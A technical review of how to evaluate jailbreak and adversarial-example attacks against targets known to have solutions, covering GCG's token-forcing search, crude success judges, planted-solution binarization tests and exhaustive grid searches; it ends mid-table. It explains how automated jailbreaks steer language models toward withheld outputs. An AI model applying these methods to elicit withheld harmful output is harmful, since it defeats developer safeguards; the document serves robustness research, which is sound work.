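# Testing jailbreak attacks on targets known to be solvable

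## Why a failed attack is ambiguous

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output its developer trained it to withhold, such as instructions for building a weapon. Researchers test this training by attacking the model, and they usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack obtains the unwanted output. A low rate may mean that the model resists jailbreaks, or only that the attack failed to find one that exists.

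Researchers can check which of these is true by running the attack on a known-solvable target, meaning a model and an unwanted output for which they already know a working input exists, perhaps because they planted it or found it by brute force. If the attack fails there, its failures on other targets are little evidence that no working input exists. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, and researchers have applied it to language models since 2023.

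*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer's intent, from prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model handles for an honest user. Both kinds of attack are searches, and a search can fail for more than one reason, so a failed attack of either kind is ambiguous.

### An attack as a search

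A precise description of a jailbreak attack must include a target behaviour, a search space, a budget and a judge. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which made automated jailbreaking practical, used two sorts of target behaviour. For 500 harmful strings, the model had to output the exact text, which was 3 to 44 tokens long (tokens are the word pieces a language model reads and writes). For 500 harmful instructions, any reasonable attempt to comply counted as success.

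The search space is the set of inputs that the attacker may try, for example every sequence of 20 tokens placed after a fixed request. A solution is an input in that set that makes the model show the target behaviour. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^90 such sequences. Nasr and colleagues give the budget as 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each step, or 256,000 queries in all. The attack can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the space, so its success depends on how well the search is guided.

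The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can be crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed a rule from Zou and colleagues that scores a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", so even harmless rambling can count as a success. Later work mostly uses another language model as the judge, which makes errors of its own. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that a strong attack may fool the judge as well as the target, so that a real success is recorded as a failure. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the robustness ranking of seven models depended on how success was measured.

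A judge's verdict is a poor guide for a search, because almost every input fails and the failures all look alike. Many automated attacks therefore minimise a stand-in, the token-forcing loss. This is the negative log-probability that the model gives to a chosen output string y after reading the input x:

L(x) = −log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of y, each predicted from the input and the tokens before it. If the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 6.9 (using natural logarithms), and at 0.99 each it is about 0.1. When the aim is to make the model comply with an instruction, Zou and colleagues use an affirmative opening as y, because they expect a model that has begun to comply to continue. They don't use a complete harmful answer, because many different answers would count as compliance.

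The loss and the judge can give conflicting results. A model may produce the target words and then refuse to continue, and in a few cases researchers have seen a chat model emit the targeted profanity and then add an apology or a disclaimer. An input may also lead to a harmful answer that opens with different words, but the loss doesn't guide the search toward that input.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack of Zou and colleagues, lowers this loss by changing a string of tokens attached to the request. Each token can only be replaced with another token, not adjusted slightly like the brightness of a pixel. GCG uses the gradient of the loss to estimate roughly which replacements would lower it, runs the model on a sample of the promising ones to get their true losses, keeps the best and repeats. The estimate is a linear approximation and each step changes a single token, so GCG is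 not guaranteed to find a solution, even where a great many exist.

### No solution, or a solution missed

Shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used two older attacks to try to make chat models emit toxic words (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, 2023). The attacks could set up to 30 tokens. When those tokens came after the user's question, the stronger attack, ARCA, succeeded in 61% of cases on LLaMA, a model with no explicit alignment training, and in 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to behave well. The other attack, GBDA, succeeded in 10% of cases on LLaMA and 1% on Vicuna.

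Carlini and colleagues saw two possible explanations for why the fine-tuning appeared to be an effective defence, and the success rates fit both. Either the aligned models were robust, meaning that the search space held no solution, or the attacks were too weak to find the solutions that existed.

The results for GCG, published a month later, show how far a success rate can depend on the search. Zou and colleagues took 100 of their harmful strings and ran four attacks against Vicuna-7B, each with 20 adjustable tokens and 500 steps. GBDA and another earlier method, PEZ, produced none of the strings, AutoPrompt produced 25%, and GCG produced 88%. A researcher who had only PEZ would have measured a success rate of zero on a model that could be made to produce at least 88 of the 100 strings. AutoPrompt and GCG have a seemingly small difference in that AutoPrompt chooses one adjustable token in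 advance and tests replacements for it, while GCG considers replacements for all 20.

It remains unclear whether any prompt could elicit the 12 strings on which GCG failed. More strings are unresolved on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%. Llama 2 may be the more robust of the two models, or it may have just as many solutions that this kind of search is bad at finding. We can't tell which from the success rates.

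A failed attack is still ambiguous with newer models and attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI; half had a 0% success rate, and one reached 82%. Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Using attacks tuned to each defence and a generous budget, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

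Some of these contrasts are hard to interpret because changing the attack often changes the search space too. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), four of six models refused all 100 single-message attacks, but every model complied in a substantial share of conversations when the attack spread the request over several turns. This does not show that the single-message attacks missed a solution, because a solution that takes several turns is outside the space of single messages. The 100 messages were also only a sample, so their failure does not show that no single-message solution exists. Any claim that no solution exists has to specify the search space it covers.

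One working input proves that the model is vulnerable, provided the judge was right, and anyone can run the input again to check. A failed search proves robustness only if it covered the entire search space, which is infeasible for 20 free tokens. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) likewise note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

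### How much a failure is worth

A failed attack can still be evidence that no solution exists. The strength of that evidence depends on the attack's power, which is the probability that it finds a solution when one exists. Blind sampling can have very low power. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical system that fails on one random input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the system has none.

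Bayes' rule turns this into a number. Let r be the probability, before the attack runs, that the model is robust in the sense of having no solution in the search space. If it is robust, the attack is certain to fail. If it is not, the attack fails with probability 1 − power. Hence

P(robust given failure) = r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − power))

Suppose r = 0.5, so that the evaluator starts out undecided. A failure raises the probability of robustness from 0.50 to 0.53 for a weak attack with a power of 0.11, and to 0.95 for a strong attack with a power of 0.95. The failure multiplies the odds of robustness by 1/(1 − power), which is about 1.12 for the weak attack and 20 for the strong one.

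The conclusion also depends on the starting probability, r. Someone who has seen many defences broken might start at r = 0.1. A failure by the weak attack then raises the probability to about 0.11, and a failure by the strong attack raises it only to 0.69.

These figures are illustrative, although the lower power matches ARCA's measured success rate of 11.1% on the test cases that Carlini and colleagues built in 2023 on the small model GPT-2. That rate may not hold for Vicuna or newer models. The formula also assumes a reliable judge. Rerunning a failed attack may not multiply the odds by the same factor each time, because whatever made the first run miss a solution may well make the next run miss it too.

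Evaluators cannot estimate an attack's power, its chance of finding a solution when one exists, from a target where it has only failed, because nobody knows whether that target has a solution. They have to estimate power on targets known to be solvable, then argue that those targets resemble the one in dispute. That argument can fail because power depends on both the attack and the target.

Results from Zou and colleagues give a rough idea of how much an attack's power can vary between models. On Vicuna-7B, GCG found solutions for 88 of the 100 strings and AutoPrompt found 25. At least 88 strings were therefore solvable, so AutoPrompt's power was at most 25/88, or 28%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG found 57 and AutoPrompt found 3, so AutoPrompt's power was at most 3/57, about 5%. An evaluator who had calibrated AutoPrompt on Vicuna and then trusted its failures on Llama 2 would have been far too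 confident.

### The same mistake in image classification

Researchers working on image classifiers had met this problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an image that has been changed, usually too slightly to notice, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The attack searches for one among all images within a fixed distance of the original. From about 2017, many papers proposed defences, and the defended classifiers kept much of their accuracy under the standard attacks.

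In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) asked whether models that withstand current attacks are free of adversarial examples or merely robust to those attacks. They distinguished the true adversarial risk, which is the expected loss when every image is changed in the worst allowed way, from the risk measured with a particular attack. No attack can do more damage than the worst case, so the measured risk can equal the true risk but never exceed it. They called the gap the model's obscurity to that attack. To see how large the gap could get, they attacked several defences again, in some cases with SPSA, a method that estimates the slope of the loss from random trial steps and so does not need the model's gradients.

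| Defence | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | 75% | under 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | about 47% |

Some of these defenses could be broken without a new kind of search. The denoiser had survived because its evaluators built their adversarial images against the undefended classifier and then reused them on the defended one. When Uesato and colleagues aimed an ordinary gradient attack at the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to zero. The only defense in the table that did not collapse is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. Against it, SPSA succeeded and the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of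 images. The researchers called this far from conclusive, but it is better evidence than a single failed attack, because a very different search found hardly any solutions that the gradient attack had missed.

Athalye and colleagues traced many of the false successes to one cause, which they named obfuscated gradients. Such a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients but doesn't remove the inputs that would fool the model. Gradients can be obfuscated by operations with no proper derivative, randomness added when the model runs, or computation so deep that the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. Of nine defences from a 2018 conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, seven relied on this effect. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

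They also listed symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious. One is that randomly sampling 100,000 or more points finds adversarial examples when the gradient attack does not. Another is that the attack succeeds less than 100% of the time even with no limit on how far the image may change. Without that limit, the attacker can substitute a picture of something else, so a solution certainly exists and any failure is due to the search. In effect, this is already a known-solvable target, though an easy one.

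The 2019 guidelines turned such observations into a checklist. They advise evaluators to try random search on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples for each. If it finds adversarial examples that the main attack missed, the main attack needs improvement. The guidelines also warn that it is easy to design an attack that would never succeed against any model, so they recommend running a new attack first on models that others have already broken or that were built to be insecure. The binarization test of 2022 turned this recommendation into a routine procedure by planting an adversarial example in a modified classifier.

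Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the checklist's unlimited-attack check does not carry over directly to language models. Automated attacks on text typically succeed well under 100% of the time, even against undefended models with no limit on the input, and the paper infers from this that current attacks overestimate robustness. Rando and colleagues add that people working by hand still find jailbreaks that the algorithms miss, and later in 2025 Nasr and colleagues still described gradient-based attacks on language models as unreliable. Lifting the limits on an image attack gives the evaluator a target that any sound search must solve, but with text the evaluator has to establish by some other means that a solution exists before running the attack.

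## Planting an adversarial example in a modified classifier

An evaluator can guarantee that a target has a solution by planting one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers with its binarization test. The evaluator changes the last layer of a defended classifier so that every test image has an adversarial example within the allowed distance, then runs the attack from the original evaluation on the changed classifier. If the attack finds none of them, it is too weak to support a claim that the original classifier is robust.

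The researchers compare the claim that a defence is robust to a theorem, and the evaluation behind it to a proof. Anyone who doubted a defence used to have to build an attack that broke it. That is like answering a faulty proof that P ≠ NP, an open conjecture in computer science, by proving that P = NP. Mathematicians instead look for the error in the proof, which is far less work. A failed binarization test similarly exposes a flaw in the evaluation. The defence may still be robust, but the evaluation no longer gives any reason to believe so.

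### Building the classifier

A typical image classifier consists of a feature extractor and a readout. The feature extractor, written f\*, is every layer except the last. It turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The readout is the last layer, a linear function that turns the features into one score per class.

The test keeps the feature extractor and replaces only the readout. The parts of a defence that make it hard to attack, such as added noise or a discontinuous activation function, are usually in the feature extractor, so the attack should face much the same obstacles on the modified classifier as on the original.

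All thirteen defences in the study assume an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε. For twelve of them ε is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The images that the attacker may try fill a small box around the clean image x_c, which researchers call the ε-ball. For each clean image, the test has six steps:

1. Draw Nᵢ random images from inside the ball, a little away from its surface, and add the clean image. These are the inner points.
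2. Draw N_b random images that lie exactly on the surface, at distance ε from the clean image. These are the boundary points.
3. Run all of these images through the feature extractor and collect their features.
4. Train a new linear readout g that puts the inner points in class 0 and the boundary points in class 1. If g gets even one of them wrong, skip this clean image.
5. Run the original attack from the clean image against the new classifier h, which applies g to the output of f\*. The attack succeeds if it finds any image in the ball that h puts in class 1.
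6. Attack h again, this time by trying random images from the ball.

Averaging the result of step 5 over many clean images gives the attack's pass rate, which the researchers call the test score. Averaging the result of step 6 gives the random-search baseline. The test takes its name from step 4, which turns a problem with many classes into one with two.

Step 4 is also what guarantees a solution. For any boundary point x_b, perfect separation means that

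h(x_c) = 0,  h(x_b) = 1,  d(x_c, x_b) = ε

where d is the distance between two images. The point x_b lies inside the search space, and h gives it a different class from the clean image, so it is an adversarial example by definition. The argument assumes nothing about the attack or about the robustness of the original classifier. It does assume that the feature extractor returns the same features each time. If a defence adds fresh noise on every run, the features of x_b move about and may sometimes fall on the wrong side.

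Perfect separation is usually possible. A linear readout can separate a single boundary point from the inner points unless the boundary point's features are a weighted average of the inner points' features. This is rare even with a thousand inner points, because features often have hundreds of dimensions. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip images for only one defence, and only a few of them, which they attributed to randomness in that defence.

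The researchers also rescale the new readout so that its scores cover the same range as the old ones. Some weak attacks fail only because a classifier's scores are very large or very small. Without rescaling, retraining the readout could accidentally remove this obstacle and let a weak attack pass.

When a classifier doesn't end in a linear layer, the evaluator has to build a new readout of the same type as the old one. One of the thirteen defences combines the outputs of several readouts, so the researchers trained several two-class readouts for it. Another defence has a fixed vector for each class and assigns an image to the class whose vector is nearest to the image's features. For this defence, they used two of the vectors, one for the inner points and one for the boundary points, and retrained the layer that maps features to vectors. They expect the approach to be harder, and perhaps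 impossible, for classifiers that compare how likely an image is under a generative model of each class.

### Defences with a detector

Some defences add a detector, a second algorithm that rejects suspicious images. A solution then has to change the class and get past the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues leave the detector as it is and adjust the boundary points. In their "regular test", they redraw each boundary point until the detector accepts it, so that at least one solution gets past it.

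Some attacks on detectors imitate the features of an ordinary image from another class, so the regular test supplies such images. The evaluator draws extra points outside the ball that the detector also accepts, and trains the readout to put them in class 1. These points are not solutions, because the attacker is not allowed to go that far from the clean image.

A weak attack that ignores the detector could still pass the regular test, because the developers tuned the detector for the original classification problem and it may reject almost nothing in the new one. An inverted test therefore reverses the detector's verdict. The boundary points are now images that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find an image that both changes the class and triggers the detector. A sound attack has to pass both tests.

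The regular and inverted tests work as a pair because an attack that ignores the detector can't have a high pass rate on both. If the detector rejects a share q of the attack's images, the pass rate is at most 1 − q on the regular test and at most q on the inverted test, so the two rates add up to at most 1. This limit is approximate because each test trains its own readout, so q may differ between them.

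### Setting the difficulty

If solutions are everywhere in the ball, any attack will pass, so the test is useless. If they are extremely rare, the modified classifier may be harder to attack than the original, and even an attack strong enough for the original will fail. The evaluator can adjust the difficulty in three ways.

The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner points, since the readout then has to keep more of the ball in class 0, or easier by adding boundary points, since each one is another planted solution. The evaluator can also move the decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the classifier switches between the two classes. Many readouts separate the training points perfectly, but their boundaries lie at different distances from the planted solution.

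In symbols, let w be the weights of the readout, z_b the features of the planted solution and zᵢ the features of the inner point nearest to it in the direction of w. The classifier chooses class 1 when w·z + c is positive, and the evaluator sets

c = −[(1 − κ) w·zᵢ + κ w·z_b]

The switch happens at the inner point when κ = 0 and at the planted solution when κ = 1. Zimmermann and colleagues used κ = 0.999, so the planted solution clears the threshold by only a thousandth of the gap between the two points. An attack therefore has to move the input almost as far in the direction of w as the planted solution does.

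The test used 512 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For most defences, it used 999 random inner points and one boundary point. The boundary points were at corners of the box, where every pixel changes by the full ε, because this made the test even harder. The experiments took about 2,500 hours in total on a single graphics processor.

The random-search baseline measures the resulting difficulty. In principle, random search gets about as many tries as the real attack makes queries to the model, so an attack with N gradient steps is compared with N random images. The experiments used 400 random images per test, half from the interior of the ball and half from its corners, and including the corners raised the baseline considerably. Random search therefore had 20 times as many tries as a typical gradient attack of 20 steps. An attack that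 can't clearly beat random search under these terms is making little use of its gradients.

Tests on the defence of Mustafa and colleagues (2019) show how the settings separate good attacks from mediocre ones. The original evaluation used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges all the pixels in the direction given by the gradient and then moves any that have left the ball back inside it. Under PGD, the classifier still labelled 32.32% of images correctly, a measure called robust accuracy. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that tunes its own step size, reduced this to 8.16%, and FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the class, reduced it to 0.71%. As the researchers moved the decision boundary toward the planted solution, the pass rates of PGD, AutoPGD and the random-search baseline fell, while FAB still found a solution every time. On an easy version of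 the test, the three attacks would have looked much more alike.

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack finds nearly every solution. If no version allows this, the attack has failed. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the pass rate with the random-search baseline, and the attack passes only if the gap is large. This comparison is essential because almost any attack can reach a pass rate of 1.0 if the evaluator keeps making the test easier. The researchers don't say how large the gap has to be, so evaluators still have some freedom to judge their own attacks leniently.

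### Results on thirteen published defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen defences, three of which use detectors. Others had already broken eleven of them, and they broke the remaining two themselves. They could therefore test two attacks on every defence: the original and an improved one that had lowered robust accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. They required a pass rate of 0.95, and for detector defences they counted the lower of the two rates.

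| Original attack | Improved attack | Number of defences |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 7 |
| Fails | Fails | 4 |
| Passes | Passes | 2 |

Eleven of the thirteen original evaluations fell below the threshold. The two defences that nobody had yet broken are the most informative cases, because the researchers had the test results for them before they had a successful attack.

One defence was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues (2021), with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The original attack had a pass rate of 0.04, so for 96% of the images it found neither the planted solution nor any other. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for the cause and found a bug in the evaluation code. The code had failed to freeze the stored statistics that batch normalization layers use to rescale the network's internal values, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. After the researchers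 froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the pass rate rose to 1.0 and the robust accuracy of the original defence fell to at most 1%.

The other was a detector defence by Yang and colleagues (2020), with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Its original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted test. These add up to 0.89, as one would expect from an attack that ignores the detector, and the researchers confirmed that it targeted only the classifier. They wrote a new attack to change the class while matching the features of an ordinary image, so that the detector would not flag it. The new attack scored 0.99 and cut the robust accuracy to below 12%.

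In both cases, the attack scored badly and led to a large overestimate of robustness, and repairing it corrected both the score and the estimate. The thirteen defences are a one-sided sample, though, because all of the original evaluations were flawed. The results show how often the test catches a weak evaluation (eleven times out of thirteen), but they provide little evidence of how often it would reject a sound one.

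### Flawed evaluations that passed

Two flawed evaluations passed the test, for unrelated reasons. The first was of a defence by Sen and colleagues (2020) that combines several networks of different numerical precision. The evaluators used a sound attack but set it to move each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the true class. If the model had already mislabelled an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake and so raised the measured accuracy.

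The binarization test can't detect this error because the modified classifier labels its clean image correctly by construction, so the predicted class and the true class are always the same. Zimmermann and colleagues explain this using terms from software engineering. Their test is a unit test, which checks one component on its own, and this error was an integration bug, which arises only when someone connects a working component to the rest of the program incorrectly.

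The second was a defence by Zhang and Wang (2019), for which the researchers could not make the test hard enough. Even with 9,999 random inner points instead of 999, the random attack succeeded on more than 75% of the images. If all the images were alike, a 75% success rate in 400 tries would mean that roughly one random image in 290 was a solution. The researchers suspect that many more inner points would have helped. By their own rule about the gap to random search, this result is better called inconclusive than a pass.

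### Attacks that broke a defence and still failed

The improved attacks passed the test for only seven of the eleven defences whose original evaluation failed, although the paper's abstract says that they pass it. Four of the improved attacks broke the defence they targeted but scored below 0.95.

These four failures are consistent with the successful breaks, because an attack can find enough adversarial examples to discredit a defence and still miss many others. For the defences of Mustafa and colleagues and of Zhang and Xu (2020), the improved attack came from AutoAttack, a ready-made collection of attacks that nobody had adapted to either defence. The people who broke the third defence had said that their attack could be better. For the fourth, by Shan and colleagues (2020), Zimmermann and colleagues take the low score as a hint that someone may yet find a stronger attack.

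The Mustafa case supports this reading. AutoPGD, which is part of AutoAttack, had already reduced the robust accuracy to 8.16%, and few people would have looked further. But AutoPGD's pass rate dropped on the harder versions of the test, and FAB did find adversarial examples that AutoPGD had missed. There is no such confirmation for the other three defences, where the test may simply have been harder than the original problem.

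### Monitoring the attack for signs of failure

Evaluators can also expose a weak attack by examining how it runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six indicators that can be computed during or after an ordinary attack, and suggests a repair for each.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it | Substitute a simple approximation for the component at fault |
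| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random draws |
| Silent success | The attack came across an adversarial example but returned a different image | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
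| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on how far the image may change | Change the loss |

Before the attack, the evaluator checks the gradients and the stability of the predictions on a few images, since a problem there would make the run pointless. After the attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators explains why, the evaluator removes the limit on how much the image can change. This last test is known to be solvable, since any image of another class is a solution, but it is much easier than finding an adversarial example planted inside the ball.

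Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences with faulty evaluations. Robust accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and between 0% and 9% under the repaired ones. As a control, they examined an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, both with sound evaluations, and no indicator was triggered for either. The thirteen defences in the binarization study included no such control.

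The silent-success indicator led to the discovery that the versions of PGD in the four most popular software libraries for such attacks all returned the last image they had reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier and the last one did not. An attack could therefore find a solution and still report a failure. Any defence evaluated with these libraries may look more robust than it is.

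Some warnings are harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran two standard attacks on six well-regarded robust models, and for every model the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images. They concluded that the evaluations were unreliable. But they did not run a stronger attack on these models, so the result does not show whether the published accuracies are too high, or by how much.

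The indicators take little compute and point to a likely cause, whereas an evaluator who gets a pass rate of 0.04 on the binarization test learns only that something is wrong. But the indicators apply only to attacks that follow gradients and to kinds of failure that someone has already described. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation with no warning signs may still overestimate robustness. The binarization test works with any attack, including one that uses only the model's outputs, because it depends only on whether the attack finds a solution. It also detects kinds of failure that no one has described yet.

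A version of the binarization test exposed a weakness in the evaluation of a later defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere (2024), which processes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. The defence had withstood AutoAttack. When an attack started from a blank image with no limit on the changes, it also drew shapes resembling the target class, which suggested that the gradients were working. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to the original evaluation code, with the readout adjusted so that random search would not easily succeed. The code found the planted adversarial example in only 60% of cases.

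The warning from the low pass rate proved correct. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, mostly caused by the random noise. They then built an attack that averaged over the noise and replaced the rule for combining predictions with a plain average. This attack reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

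Zhang and colleagues had made the opposite mistake in their own first attempt, letting the attack exceed the allowed change. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the change from the end of the previous stage instead of from the clean image. The final images could be ten times further from the clean image than the rules permitted, which one of the defence's creators noticed. A planted solution helps catch an attack that finds too little, but it doesn't protect against one that searches outside the allowed space, which may even pass the test more easily. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

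Researchers can also compare attacks with one another. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient attacks under equal conditions. A ranking helps an evaluator choose an attack, but even the top-ranked attack may be too weak for a new defence.

### Why the test has not carried over to language models

Nobody seems to have adapted the binarization test itself to language models, though parts of it would transfer easily. An evaluator could keep all the layers of a language model except the last, sample a thousand sequences of 20 tokens, and train a two-class readout to separate one of them from the rest. If the separation were perfect, that sequence would be a planted solution, by the same argument as for images.

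However, the result would be a poor imitation of a jailbreak. The modified image classifier still makes a single decision about an image, and the attack can target the new class much as it targeted the old one. Language-model attacks such as GCG instead minimise the token-forcing loss over a whole string. A two-class readout has no string to force, so the evaluator would have to rewrite the attack's objective and would no longer be testing the original attack.

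The difficulty of the task would also be hard to set. In an image, a planted solution usually has neighbours that are also solutions, and an attack can move toward them in small steps. An attack can't change tokens in such small steps, so even a good one might miss a single planted sequence among 10^90 possibilities. Failing to find it would therefore be little evidence that the attack is weak.

Some developers plant solutions in language models as a defence. *Snare* (2026) fine-tunes a model on rare strings as traps, so that an automated attack that converges on one leaves recognisable traces in its result. Shan and colleagues had tried a similar honeypot for image classifiers, and it is one of the thirteen defences that attackers broke.

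In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested attacks using the same principle as Zimmermann and colleagues but a different method. They left the language model unchanged and searched for solutions it already had, which is feasible because a computer can try every token sequence if the sequences are short enough.

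## Searching small spaces exhaustively

If a search space is small enough, an evaluator can try every input in it to find out which targets are solvable, without planting a solution. The evaluator then runs the attack in the same space and counts the solvable targets it misses. Most search spaces are far too large for this, so researchers have studied attacks with only a few adjustable settings or restricted the search to a small part of a large space. For small networks, they can also use a solver that rules out whole regions of the space at once.

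### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) studies an attacker who can only rotate and shift an image. Three numbers describe every attack: an angle of up to 30 degrees either way, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, each of up to about 10% of the image's width. The researchers tried 31 angles and 5 values for each shift, a grid of 775 combinations. They compared this grid with a 200-step gradient attack and with the worst of ten random combinations.

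| Image collection | Accuracy with no attack | Under the gradient attack | Under ten random tries | Under the full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 80% | 73% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 63% | 20% | 3% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 76% | 63% | 48% | 31% |

On CIFAR-10, the grid search lowered accuracy by 90 percentage points and the gradient attack by 30, so the gradient attack's power was about a third. Ten random guesses had a power of about 80%.

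Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift to see why gradient attacks did poorly. The plots had many low peaks and large flat regions, so an attack that climbs from a random starting point usually stops at a peak too low to fool the classifier. When the attacker changes pixels individually, gradient attacks get stuck much less often and work well. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an attack with high power in one search space will have high power in another.

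A grid can also miss solutions that lie between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) checked for this by repeating some experiments with a finer grid of 7,500 transformations. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the coarser grid had missed few vulnerable images.

### Subspace grid-sweep

A grid over individual pixels is out of the question. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, and allowing just two settings for each would give more than 10^924 images. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, instead search a slice of the space with one to six dimensions. They call the method subspace grid-sweep:

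1. Choose K directions v₁ … v_K at right angles to one another, with K between 1 and 6. Each direction is a list of 3,072 numbers, so a step along it can change many pixels at once in fixed proportions.
2. Divide each direction into B bins and try every grid point that lies within the allowed distance of the clean image.
3. Try the same number of random points from the same slice, because the grid may miss solutions between its points or near the edge.
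4. Run the gradient attack PGD inside the slice, with 1, 10 or 20 random starting points.
5. Count an image as known to be vulnerable if any of these searches fooled the classifier, and report the share of such images that each search found.

Every image in the slice has the form

x′ = x + a₁v₁ + … + a_K v_K,  with a₁² + … + a_K² ≤ ε²

where x is the clean image and ε is the allowed distance, which was 0.5 in the experiments. The attack therefore has to choose only K numbers.

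The method needs a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same image the same answer. With a randomised defence, a single query isn't enough to tell whether a grid point is a solution. If the defence classifies an image correctly 99% of the time, an attacker who submits it 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one error. Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed, which hardly changed the measured robustness of two of the three defences they studied. For the third, DiffPure, fixing the seed lowered robust accuracy from 88% to 67%, so results for the deterministic copy don't always apply to the original.

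They demonstrated the grid-sweep on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that others had already broken. It keeps only the k largest values in a layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is unreliable for guiding an attack.

| Model | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
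|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

On the undefended model, PGD found every image known to be vulnerable with ten or more starts. On the defended model, it missed 37% of them with one start and 9% with twenty. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the defence makes adversarial examples harder for gradient methods to find but no less common. These percentages support only the first claim, because they count only images known to be vulnerable on each model. The table would look the same if the defence had also made half the images safe.

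Restarts narrow the gap because PGD succeeds only if the gradient leads from its starting point to a solution, and each restart tries another starting point. But they help less than the single-start success rate of 63% suggests. If each start had that chance on every vulnerable image, ten starts would miss about one image in 20,000. They missed 14%, so there must be some images on which almost every start fails. Ten more starts recovered only another five percentage points.

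The results for k-Winners-Take-All also depend on the number of dimensions. The grid sizes below are upper limits because the researchers skip grid points beyond the allowed distance.

| Dimensions | Bins per direction | Largest possible grid | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
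| 2 | 51 | 2,601 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 21 | 9,261 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
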